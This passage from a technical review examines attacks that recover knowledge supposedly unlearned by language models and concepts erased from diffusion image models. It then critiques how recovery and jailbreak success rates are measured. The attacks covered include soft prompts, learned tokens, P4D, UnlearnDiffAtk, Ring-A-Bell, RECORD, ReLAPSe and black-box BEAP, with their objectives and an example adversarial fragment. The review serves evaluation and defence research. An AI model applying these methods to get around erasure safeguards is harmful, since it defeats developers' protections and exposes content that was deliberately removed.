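The symbol $\|$ means that one sequence follows the other. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number in the added vectors changes by the same amount. The attack updates all the vectors at once, without a shortlist or trial swaps, and they can move any distance from the embeddings of real words. This gives it more freedom than any other attack on the input, but it requires full white-box access.

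The target $y$ in this formula is the opening of a reply, not the forgotten answer. For TOFU it is always "Sure, the answer is", and for Harry Potter it is a similar opening that GPT-4 wrote for each question without giving the answer away. The search pushes the model to start answering, and the rest of the reply has to come from the model. Because the optimisation doesn't use the correct answer, it can't write that answer into the vectors, which was the main doubt about Yuan and colleagues' within-query suffixes. Schwinn and colleagues use the correct answers only afterwards, to check the replies generated throughout the search, and they count a question as recovered if any reply is right.

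On the 55 Harry Potter questions, the best soft prompt raised the unlearned model's rate from 3.6% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for the original model on a single try. A single vector did at least as well as five or twenty, and one prompt for all the questions did better than a separate prompt for each. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting, because a search with too much freedom finds vectors that produce the opening words but spoil what comes after. A prompt they trained on a quarter of the questions still recovered answers to 28.6% of the others.

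The 30.9% includes answers that Schwinn and colleagues read from the model's intermediate layers, which requires more access than sending it an input. The best rate from the normal output alone was 25.5%. Repeating the plain question 100 times had given 27.8%, so full access to the gradients gave the attacker no advantage over repetition on this test. When they combined the two attacks, the rate reached 38.2%. This was higher than the original model's rate, but the comparison favours the attack because the original was asked each question only once.

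On TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget two of the fictitious authors, once by gradient ascent and once with a retain loss added. They scored the replies by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. Plain questions gave 0.28 and 0.26, and soft prompts gave between 0.49 and 0.54, with 0.52 on questions not used to find the prompts. Part of that rise may not come from memory, because a model that has stopped refusing and repeats the author's name and the wording of the question, as answers usually do, shares many words with the true answer even when it gets the fact wrong. Running the same soft prompts on a model fine-tuned on only the other 198 authors would show how much of the rise this explains, but Schwinn and colleagues did not try it.

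## Prompts that recover images from diffusion models

To judge whether a prompt has recovered an erased concept, researchers rely on an image classifier or, for art styles, sometimes on people's ratings, as they do in clean tests of erasure. They can't check the image against a single true answer, as they can when a language model names a fictitious author's genre, because a picture of any church counts as a church. The measured recovery rate for images therefore depends on the classifier or raters as well as on the model.

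Many phrases can also evoke the same visual concept. Van Gogh's name evokes his style, and the title of one of his paintings or a description of thick, swirling brushstrokes might too. Erasure methods usually train on the name and a few related phrases. An attacker with the weights can also search the continuous space between words, as soft prompt attacks do for language models. Choosing the starting noise or lightly retraining the model can also recover erased images.

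### Learning a new word for an erased concept

The earliest of the attacks described here gives the erased model a new word. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, collected a few pictures of each erased concept from Google Images and used them to learn the vector for a made-up word. They add known noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, run the denoiser with a prompt that contains the made-up word, and compare the predicted noise with the noise they added. Gradient descent then adjusts the word's vector $v$ to reduce the error:

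$$v^\star = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t, c(v), t)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed image with noise added to level $t$, $c(v)$ is the prompt containing the new word, and $\theta_u$ is the erased model's weights. This is the usual loss for training a diffusion model, except that the weights are fixed and only the vector $v$ is updated. The attacker needs white-box access to the erased model but not to the original model.

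Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) weakens the attention that links the concept's words to the image. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them, and Ablating Concepts (AC) trains the model to treat the concept as a related or more general one. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else under the concept's name. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, change only how the sampler runs.

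For ten everyday objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures from ordinary prompts and 57.9% of pictures from the learned words, averaged over all seven methods. The original model scored 77.9%. Two of the methods, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, raise these averages but don't alter the weights, so a successful attack on them is not evidence of whether erasure removes information from the weights. For the five methods that do alter the weights, the average was 3.5% with ordinary prompts and 50.0% with the learned words.

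The attack failed in some cases that the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues say that it fully circumvents all seven methods, but against FMN it recovered no churches or English springer spaniels, and chain saws in only 0.2% of pictures. A low score doesn't always mean the attack failed. For cassette players, the learned word scored 6.2% on the ESD model, but the original model scores only 6.4%, so the attack recovered nearly everything this classifier could detect.

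For art styles, 50 people rated from one to five how closely a picture matched an artist's real work. The average rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned word, which was higher than the rating for the original model's own pictures. Because the word was learned from real paintings, it may carry some information about them into the model, so Pham and colleagues ran two controls. They compared concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with others that are probably absent, and they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data. In both, the attack worked much worse on concepts missing from the training data, which supports the view that the erased models still held most of what it recovered.

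The learned words also worked in the original model. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure moves a concept to a different place among the input vectors without removing it. A simpler explanation is that the two models respond alike to inputs the erasure training never covered.

### From vectors to text that can be typed

Nobody can type a learned vector into a public image service. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, turned the search into one over real tokens. Their method, P4D, begins with the original model, which draws a picture from an ordinary prompt $P$ that names the concept. It then looks for a prompt $P^\star$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise:

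$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P4D}} = \big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, P, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t, P^\star, t)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights. The search keeps a set of freely moving vectors. At each step, it replaces every vector with the nearest real token, computes the gradient for those tokens, and applies it to the free vectors. A token changes once its vector has drifted closer to another. One variant writes a whole prompt from scratch, and the other inserts new tokens at regular intervals into the original prompt, which keeps it more readable.

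P4D requires the weights of both the original and the erased model. Chin and colleagues present it as a tool for developers to test an erased model before releasing it. It makes little sense as an attack, because anyone with the original weights can already use them to generate images in Van Gogh's style. On a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, P4D found variants that got past the safety methods for about half the prompts those methods had previously handled.

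UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, published a month later, does without the original model. The method starts from a picture $x$ of the erased concept and asks which prompt best explains it. For any prompt $c$, let

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t, c, t)\big\rVert_2^2$$

be the erased model's average error in predicting noise added to the picture. A denoiser makes smaller errors when the prompt fits the picture, so its errors can serve as a classifier. If every candidate prompt is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

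$$p(c_i\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid c_j)} \approx \frac{e^{-E(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}},$$

where $-E$ stands in for the log-likelihood of the picture. The attacker wants the prompt $c'$ with the highest probability. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{-E(c')}$ gives

$$p(c'\mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{E(c')}\sum_{c_j\neq c'} e^{-E(c_j)}}.$$

The remaining sum involves only the other prompts, so nothing the attacker does to $c'$ changes it. The probability is therefore highest when $E(c')$ is lowest, and the objective becomes

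$$c^\star = \arg\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t, c', t)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive their loss using an upper bound, which they show is tight when there are only two candidate prompts. The factoring above shows that the bound is unnecessary however many prompts there are, as long as the others are fixed. The loss is the same one that Pham and colleagues minimised, but with real tokens in place of a free vector. It uses the noise that was actually added, whereas P4D's loss uses the original model's prediction of that noise.

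### Van Gogh's wheatfield

In one example, Zhang and colleagues attack an ESD model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style. Given the prompt "wheatfield with crows by vincent van gogh", the model generates a picture without his style. The attacker downloads a suitable painting from the internet and puts a few placeholder tokens in front of the prompt. The search then adds noise to the painting at 50 levels, measures how well the model predicts the noise, and uses the gradient to find better tokens, repeating this for 40 rounds. It returns the fragment "leonardnon pedro", and when this is placed in front of the same prompt, the model generates a picture in Van Gogh's style again.

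The fragment doesn't describe the style, and the prompt already contained the painter's name. The fragment probably works because the text encoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. A few odd tokens at the front change the vectors for "van gogh", moving them away from the ones that ESD trained the denoiser to avoid. In a comparison on explicit content, adding tokens at the front succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the same number at the end, which fits this explanation.

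The attack is far from certain to succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 50 Van Gogh prompts and a classifier that distinguishes 129 styles. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for one of the ESD model's pictures without the attack and for 16 with it. It ranked Van Gogh in the top three for 8 pictures without the attack and 38 with it. Zhang and colleagues consider the first measure too strict, but the second counts some pictures that the classifier rated as more like another painter's. Finding the tokens for one prompt took about 39 minutes, compared with 51 for P4D, which had nearly the same success rate.

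Target pictures from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, worked just as well against this ESD model, so an attacker doesn't need pictures from the model that the developer unlearned.

Much of the gain may not require optimisation. In a control on explicit content, the original prompts succeeded 20% of the time against ESD, prompts with random added text 58%, and UnlearnDiffAtk 76%. The random text was tried 40 times, matching the attack's 40 optimisation steps, and accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Randomly changing the starting noise succeeded only 14% of the time, but that is the average per try, so it doesn't show how often at least one of 40 tries would have worked.

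### Finding words without the erased model

Ring-A-Bell, from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, never runs the erased model during its search. It uses only a text encoder, such as the public CLIP model that Stable Diffusion relies on. The attacker writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh, one pair might be "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh" and "a harbour at night". Subtracting the second prompt's vectors from the first's removes most of what the two share, and averaging over $N$ pairs gives a direction for the concept:

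$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\{f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\neg c})\big\}.$$

The function $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^c$ is the prompt with the concept, and $P_i^{\neg c}$ is the one without it. The attacker adds this direction to an ordinary prompt $P$ and searches for a string of $K$ tokens whose encoding comes closest to the sum:

$$\min_{\hat P\in S^K}\; \big\lVert f(\hat P) - \big(f(P) + \eta\,\hat c\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

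Here $S$ is the vocabulary, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the concept enters the prompt. Because the search is over discrete tokens, Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. They can run it in advance and paste the resulting prompts into any model, including online services such as Midjourney. For inappropriate content, they report that the method raises the success rate against most erasure methods by more than 30%.

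Ring-A-Bell does much worse on styles and objects. In a 2026 comparison, it scores 0% for Van Gogh on an ESD model, where plain prompts already score 2%. For churches, the rate falls from 14% with plain prompts to 2%. The search looks for text whose encoder vectors resemble those of the concept's name, and ESD trains the denoiser to steer away from those vectors. The search gets no feedback from the erased model, so it can't adjust toward prompts that would work better.

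### Replacing one token at a time

RECORD, from *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), again requires full white-box access. It uses P4D's loss, averaged over several noisy images, so it needs both the original and the erased model. It searches by coordinate descent, starting with 64 random tokens and changing one at a time, in random order of position.

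At each position $s$, the method tries $J = 64$ random tokens $c_j$ and computes how the loss would change with a small movement of each token's vector. It averages these gradients,

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nabla_{c_j}\hat L\big(y(c_j,s)\big),$$

where $y(c_j,s)$ is the current prompt with $c_j$ at position $s$. The greedy coordinate gradient attack on language models takes its gradient at the current token only. Averaging over many tokens should give a more reliable estimate. RECORD uses $\bar g$ to score the whole vocabulary, runs the 64 most promising tokens through the model, and picks the one with the lowest loss. It keeps the change only if the loss also falls on a fixed reference set of noisy pictures, so a lucky result on one picture can't mislead the search.

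Over 20 passes through the prompt, RECORD visits positions 1,280 times, computes about 82,000 gradients and tries as many replacements. UnlearnDiffAtk takes 40 optimisation steps. RECORD's higher success rates come partly from this much larger search.

On the ESD model for Van Gogh, RECORD raised recovery from 3.4% to 64.0%, while P4D reached 6.6% and UnlearnDiffAtk 5.4%. Beerens and colleagues base their claim of a tenfold improvement over earlier attacks on these results. The factor is smaller elsewhere, such as on UCE, where P4D reached 67.2% and RECORD 97.6%. The comparison also puts UnlearnDiffAtk at a disadvantage, because it was designed to add three tokens to a prompt that already names the painter, and here it had to fill a 64-token prompt. On AC it reached 17.0%, compared with 32.2% for the plain prompt with no attack.

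RECORD recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD more often with longer prompts, in 26.2% of pictures with 16 tokens, 40.0% with 32, and 64.0% with 64. When Beerens and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without limiting the search to real tokens, the rate reached 99.8%, slightly higher than the original model's 99.4%. Some of the difference between the prompt attack and the vector attack therefore comes from the difficulty of searching over tokens.

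The erasure method ScissorHands resisted even the vector attack on some objects, holding recovery of parachutes to at most 4.8%. It also lowers the quality of the model's other pictures more than its rivals do, so part of this resistance probably comes from a general loss of ability. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts but leaves the denoiser untouched, so an attacker who supplies vectors directly bypasses the only part that was changed. Typed prompts still pass through the encoder, but RECORD used them to recover Van Gogh's style in 33.0% of pictures.

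### Training a model to write the prompts

UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD start a new search for every prompt. Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, instead train a language model to write prompts that work. The writer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which receives an ordinary prompt and instructions to rewrite it. For each new prompt $y$, the erased model predicts the noise in a target picture at 12 noise levels, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The reward is the improvement:

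$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_{t_k},\varnothing,t_k)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_{t_k},y,t_k)\rVert^2\Big).$$

For a given picture and noise, the first term is the same whatever the prompt. The highest reward therefore goes to the prompt with the lowest prediction error, as in UnlearnDiffAtk. What differs is how the search improves the prompt. The writer produces eight prompts at a time, and each one receives a score relative to its group,

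$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}.$$

Reinforcement learning then makes the prompt writer more likely to produce prompts like the better ones. The attacker doesn't need gradients through the erased denoiser, but must be able to run it on noisy images of their choice, which an ordinary image service doesn't allow.

Kolton and colleagues train the writer in two ways. The single-target version trains on one picture for up to 1,000 steps and stops when a prompt brings the concept back. The global version trains on all the target pictures together for 25 to 50 rounds, then writes new prompts without further search. On the ESD model, the single-target version recovered churches 96% of the time and the global version 84%. For garbage trucks the rates were 82% and 50%, and for Van Gogh's style 44% and 34%. The global version takes more training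 but is much faster to use, and its results show that one strategy can work for many prompts.

Some of the prompts are plain. Kolton and colleagues instruct the writer to change the original prompt drastically, using barely related words if that helps, but it rewrote "Parachute in a forest canopy" as a longer sentence about a colourful parachute floating among green leaves. The new sentence still contains the word "parachute", which ESD had supposedly disabled. If prompts like this explain much of the 98% success rate on parachutes, ordinary users could get around the erasure by accident. For a painting of the bridge at Trinquetaille, the writer planned to evoke Van Gogh's style by describing his technique, mentioning thick paint and bold brushstrokes.

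The rates for these attacks aren't fully comparable, but they show how much erasure methods differ. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of pictures or prompts that showed the concept, first without the attack and then with it. The rates for the learned word, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD are for erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. So are the no-attack rates beside ReLAPSe, which Kolton and colleagues took from Zhang and colleagues. SPM adds a small removable module that blocks the concept.

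| Erased concept and method | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD | ReLAPSe, single-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | – | 2 → 32 | 3.4 → 64.0 | 2 → 44 |
| Van Gogh, FMN | – | 10 → 56 | 17.6 → 76.8 | 10 → 68 |
| Van Gogh, AC | – | 12 → 77 | 32.2 → 94.0 | 12 → 74 |
| Van Gogh, UCE | – | 62 → 94 | 52.8 → 97.6 | 62 → 96 |
| Van Gogh, SPM | – | – | 45.4 → 95.6 | – |
| Church, ESD | 0.8 → 87.4 | 14 → 60 | 20.2 → 75.2 | 14 → 96 |
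| Church, FMN | 0.0 → 0.0 | 52 → 96 | – | 52 → 100 |
| Church, AC | 0.4 → 72.6 | – | – | – |
| Church, UCE | 10.0 → 82.2 | – | – | – |
| Church, SPM | – | – | 84.6 → 92.2 | – |

Several of the models had hardly lost the concept to begin with. UCE still painted in Van Gogh's style in more than half of the clean tests, and SPM drew churches in 84.6% of them. An attacked rate above 90% means much less there than on ESD. The clean rates also differ between laboratories. FMN drew no churches for Pham and colleagues and drew them for 52% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, so the same name evidently covers models that behave very differently. (The 77% for AC is probably a misprint, since 50 prompts can only give even percentages.)

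ReLAPSe's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk is partly due to Kolton and colleagues sampling several prompts for each test case and counting a success if any one of them works. They also take the results for competing attacks from other papers, and these results are inconsistent. For P4D against FMN on Van Gogh, they report 54% in one table and 4% in another. In the latter table, ZIUM, an older attack that also uses a language model to write its prompts, reaches 86% for Van Gogh on ESD, compared with ReLAPSe's 44%. ReLAPSe does better on churches, with 96% to ZIUM's 62%.

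### An attack that sees only pictures

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, May 2026) presents BEAP, a black-box attack designed for use on image services. The attacker knows which concept the developer erased but has no access even to the model's text encoder.

BEAP first computes a concept direction from paired prompts, as Ring-A-Bell does, but with a separately obtained text encoder that needn't match the target's. It then ranks the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words, by how closely each one matches that direction. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, uses the top words to write ten prompts that describe the concept without its main words. The image service generates a picture for each prompt, and three automatic scores measure whether the concept is present, how well the picture matches the original request, and how good it looks.

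The search ends when a picture passes all three thresholds, or after ten rounds (100 pictures). Between rounds, the method samples three of the ten prompts, favouring those whose pictures best match the request, and returns them to the language model with their scores. The method keeps the three scores separate so that the language model can distinguish prompts that failed because the concept was missing from those that failed because the picture was poor.

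The main test measured how often BEAP's prompts produced explicit content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 under five erasure methods. A detector not used in the search found such content in 97.8% of cases on average, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The search needed about 32 images per prompt. The original model produced explicit content for only 50% of the unmodified prompts, so much of BEAP's success must come from writing better prompts, and the 97.8% doesn't measure how much erased content came back.

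A smaller test on golf balls is easier to interpret. A model treated with Receler, which adds a trained "eraser" to the cross-attention layers, drew no golf balls from 50 plain prompts, while the original model drew them from 98%. BEAP recovered golf balls in 92% of cases, and Ring-A-Bell in 8%. Without its list of related words, BEAP still recovered them in 86% of cases, so most of its success comes from the language model and its feedback. Komaei Koma and colleagues used one network to detect golf balls during the search and another to count them afterwards, which guards against prompts that only fool the first detector. This doesn't rule out that the model is following a detailed description of a small, dimpled white ball.

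Komaei Koma and colleagues found golf balls in 88% of UCE's pictures before any attack. Pham and colleagues had measured 0.2% for the same method, object, base model and classifier architecture. Pham and colleagues used the single prompt "A photo of a golf ball", while Komaei Koma and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 50 different prompts containing the words "golf ball". If the two UCE models were otherwise alike, varying the prompt was enough to make the model produce golf balls again.

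BEAP's prompts read like ordinary English. A gibberish detector flagged 26% of them, compared with 51% of the original benchmark prompts and all of Ring-A-Bell's. A service could block Ring-A-Bell with a simple filter for nonsense text, but that filter would reject a larger share of its users' normal prompts than of BEAP's prompts.

### Newer generators

Since Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, developers have moved to image generators with different designs. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several erasure methods for two of these, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Both use a transformer instead of a U-Net and are trained by flow matching, so they predict the direction in which a noisy image should move, whereas older models predict the noise itself. An attacker could adapt UnlearnDiffAtk by measuring the error in the predicted direction. BEAP would need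 no change because it uses only the finished images. RECORD would have to search through the newer models' larger text encoders, which would slow down each of its many trial replacements.

Success rates on the old model do not reliably predict how well such adaptations would work. Zhang and colleagues tested explicit-content prompts, optimised against an ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on FMN models. The prompts succeeded 82% of the time on version 1.4, 39% on version 2.0 and 49% on version 2.1. Part of the drop on 2.0 occurred because its training data had been filtered, leaving less to recover. An attacker who optimised prompts directly against the newer models would probably do better.

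## What a recovery rate measures

The experiments described so far made anywhere from one attempt per question to several thousand, and judged success by methods as different as counting shared words and running an image classifier. Most of their recovery rates fit one formula. For $N$ forgotten items and $k$ attempts at each,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} J(r_{ij}, y_i) > \tau\Big],$$

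where $r_{ij}$ is the model's reply to attempt $j$ on item $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, $J$ is the judge's score and $\tau$ is the threshold for a leak. The term in the sum is 1 if any attempt on the item succeeds and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the name "attack success rate" for this reason. It suggests the share of attacks that work, when the number is the share of goals that at least one attack reached. A search that fails 999 times and then succeeds scores the same as one that succeeds immediately.

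The experimenter chooses $N$, $k$, $J$ and $\tau$, and changing any of them changes $R$ while the model's weights stay the same.

### The questions

Gupta and colleagues asked unlearned models 40 questions about two fictitious TOFU authors, putting each question in eight ways: directly, as a hypothetical, as a role-play, as multiple choice, as a text to complete, with step-by-step reasoning, with a claim of authority, and with a fake system instruction. This gives 320 responses per unlearning method. The rates for NPO (72.8%) and AltPO (75.3%) differ by eight responses. If all 320 responses were independent, the standard error of each rate would be about 2.4 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. The real uncertainty is larger because the responses all come from the same 40 questions about two authors.

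Some answers are also easier to guess than others. One of the 40 questions asks for the gender of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the reply "male" counts as a clear leak, although a model that had never seen the name would probably give the same answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of jailbreaks. Of ten prompts about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy, they judged only one a clear violation and two clearly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of how well the model's safeguards work.

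### The number of attempts

If a model leaks an answer in 2% of its replies, the chance of at least one leak in 64 replies is $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, make the number of attempts part of the measure. They define leak@k as the expected highest leakage score among $k$ independent samples,

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big],$$

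where $S_j$ is the score of sample $j$, between 0 and 1. The simplest estimate is to draw $k$ samples and keep the highest score, which is correct on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw $n = 200$ samples per question and average the highest score over every possible choice of $k$ from them. With the scores sorted so that $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and $s_{(0)} = 0$, that average is

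$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)} - s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1 - \frac{\binom{j-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ chosen samples come from the $j-1$ lowest scores. When every score is 0 or 1 and $c$ of the $n$ samples leak, only one term of the sum remains:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 4 leaks in 200 samples and $k = 64$, this gives

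$$1 - \frac{136\cdot135\cdot134\cdot133}{200\cdot199\cdot198\cdot197} \approx 79\%.$$

The result is higher than 73%, even though 4 in 200 is also 2%, because the estimator corrects for a bias in the simple formula. The observed share is only an estimate of the true probability $p$, and the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so an underestimate of $p$ lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Putting the observed share into the simple formula therefore gives a figure that is too low on average.

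Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors. They used an entailment model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. Each reply scored 0 or 1, so leak@k here is the expected percentage of questions with at least one leak. LoUK is an unlearning method designed to change few parameters, and BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that ranks its forget and retain goals instead of adding them together.

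| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Retrained | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues say that the number of samples hardly changes how the methods rank, but LoUK is an exception, leaking less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on one sample and more often on 128. The retrained model reaches 62.2% even though it was never trained on these authors. Much of the rise must therefore come from guesses and judging errors. RULE, the training method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, held the rate at 128 samples to 4.1%.

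The one-sample rate doesn't determine the rest of the row. If NPO leaked every answer with the same probability of 20.6%, eight samples would reveal 84% of them, but the measured figure is 47.6%. The leaks are concentrated in some questions, while others almost never leak. To summarise the whole curve, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit

$$L_k = 1 - (1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_k$ is leak@k and a larger $\gamma$ means faster growth. For NPO, with $\gamma = 0.223$, the fit predicts 73% at 128 samples, close to the measured value. For LoUK it predicts 52%, eight points too low, because LoUK's leakage starts slowly and catches up later.

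Averaging over samples hides this growth. When the NPO model always picked the most likely token, it leaked the answers to 19.0% of the questions. With random sampling, the average leakage per reply was 20.5%. The average changed little because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had been safe now leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked before now did so in only 62.4%.

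The effect of extra samples depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$. At $p = 0.2$ this is often a single token, so 128 samples are nearly identical, and leakage on TOFU barely rose with $k$ even at a high temperature. The results in the table come from unrestricted sampling at temperature 1.

An example from MUSE shows that a rare leak can still contain a complete answer. The forgotten fact was the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50, which appeared in two of 500 replies. In those two, the probability the model gave each digit rose from an average of 18% for the first to 86% for the last. An unlikely first token was enough to lead the model to the rest of the price. At this rate, 128 samples would include the price at least once about 40% of the time.

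The MUSE news questions have short answers, and Reisizadeh and colleagues scored each reply by the share of the answer's words it contained. Leak@k is therefore an average of best scores here, not a percentage of questions. It rose from 0.38 with one sample to 0.97 with 128 for the original model, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. These figures are probably noisier than the TOFU ones. Under the estimator above, each additional sample can add no more than the one before, but the original model's score rises by 0.06 with the second sample and by 0.19 with the next two.

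If leakage doesn't rise as more samples are drawn, the model may have stopped giving usable answers. On the biology part of WMDP, leakage from the RMU model rose with the number of samples, but the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance. Its written answers contained no detectable leaks because they were mostly gibberish or strings of placeholders. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model and 12.4% for the original model.

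Comparisons between attacks often ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an optimised suffix. The study used the best of 392 replies for its own method but only one reply for the suffix. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded for 83% of them. Another study, which used a different judge, had reported a similar rate of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Any attack that makes many attempts on an unlearned model should also be compared with repeated sampling of unaltered prompts, as Rybak and colleagues did for REBEL.

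### Lucky guesses

More attempts also mean more chances to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among four options will include the right one at least once in ten independent guesses with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac34\right)^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

A search that stops at the first correct letter would count this as a 94% recovery rate, even for a model with no knowledge of the subject.

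Real rewordings are far from independent. A model that lacks the information and picks B will probably pick B again when the question is slightly rephrased. If all ten rewordings produced the same letter, the chance of a correct answer would remain 25%. The true chance for such a model lies between 25% and the figure for independent rewordings, and the experimenter has to measure it because the number of rewordings alone doesn't determine it. One way is to run the same search on a model that never had the information. An easier check is to give the search a wrong letter as its target. If the search can produce the wrong letter nearly as often as the right one, the recovery rate mostly measures how easily the model's choice can be changed.

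Answers to open questions are harder to guess, but sometimes only slightly. In one MUSE question, the correct answer is 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Reisizadeh and colleagues print the most revealing of 64 replies from each model, and the retrained model's reply also contains 669. That model was not trained on the article, but new route numbers tend to resemble old ones. The scoring also made guessing easier, because any reply containing the right number received full marks, whatever else it contained.

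### The judge and the threshold

If $\alpha$ is the true share of leaking replies, a judge with a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR will report, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

when each item gets one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to make a comparison fair. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs. Unlearning methods produce very different wrong answers, from polite refusals to gibberish, so the same thing could easily happen with them.

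Repeated sampling makes a false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would have a 96% chance of flagging at least one of 64 such replies if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) demonstrates the effect on jailbreaks, using more than 6,000 human-labelled responses. In one comparison, an attack that samples many replies had the highest success rate, but multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, moved it to last place. The study found judges little better than chance, but people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which made the test unusually hard. Checking a reply against a known answer should also be easier than deciding whether it is harmful.

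Gupta and colleagues did have a known answer for each question, and their judge still made serious mistakes. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU, and it counted scores above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as leaks. One of the researchers then read ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with seven of the verdicts. They had picked the ten to cover all the methods and prompt types, so 70% isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy, but the individual cases are informative:

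| Response | Judge's score | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 0.953 | leak |
| Wrong jobs for an author's parents | 0.739 | no leak |
| Correct literary prize | 0.646 | leak |
| Correct account of the parents' influence | 0.629 | leak |
| Correct themes | 0.412 | leak |
| General remarks on identity and writing | 0.214 | partial leak |
| Wrong genre (computer programming) | 0.213 | no leak |
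| Correct gender identity, with long disclaimers | 0.190 | leak |
| Wrong books (programming manuals) | 0.189 | no leak |
| Says it has no details | 0.150 | no leak |

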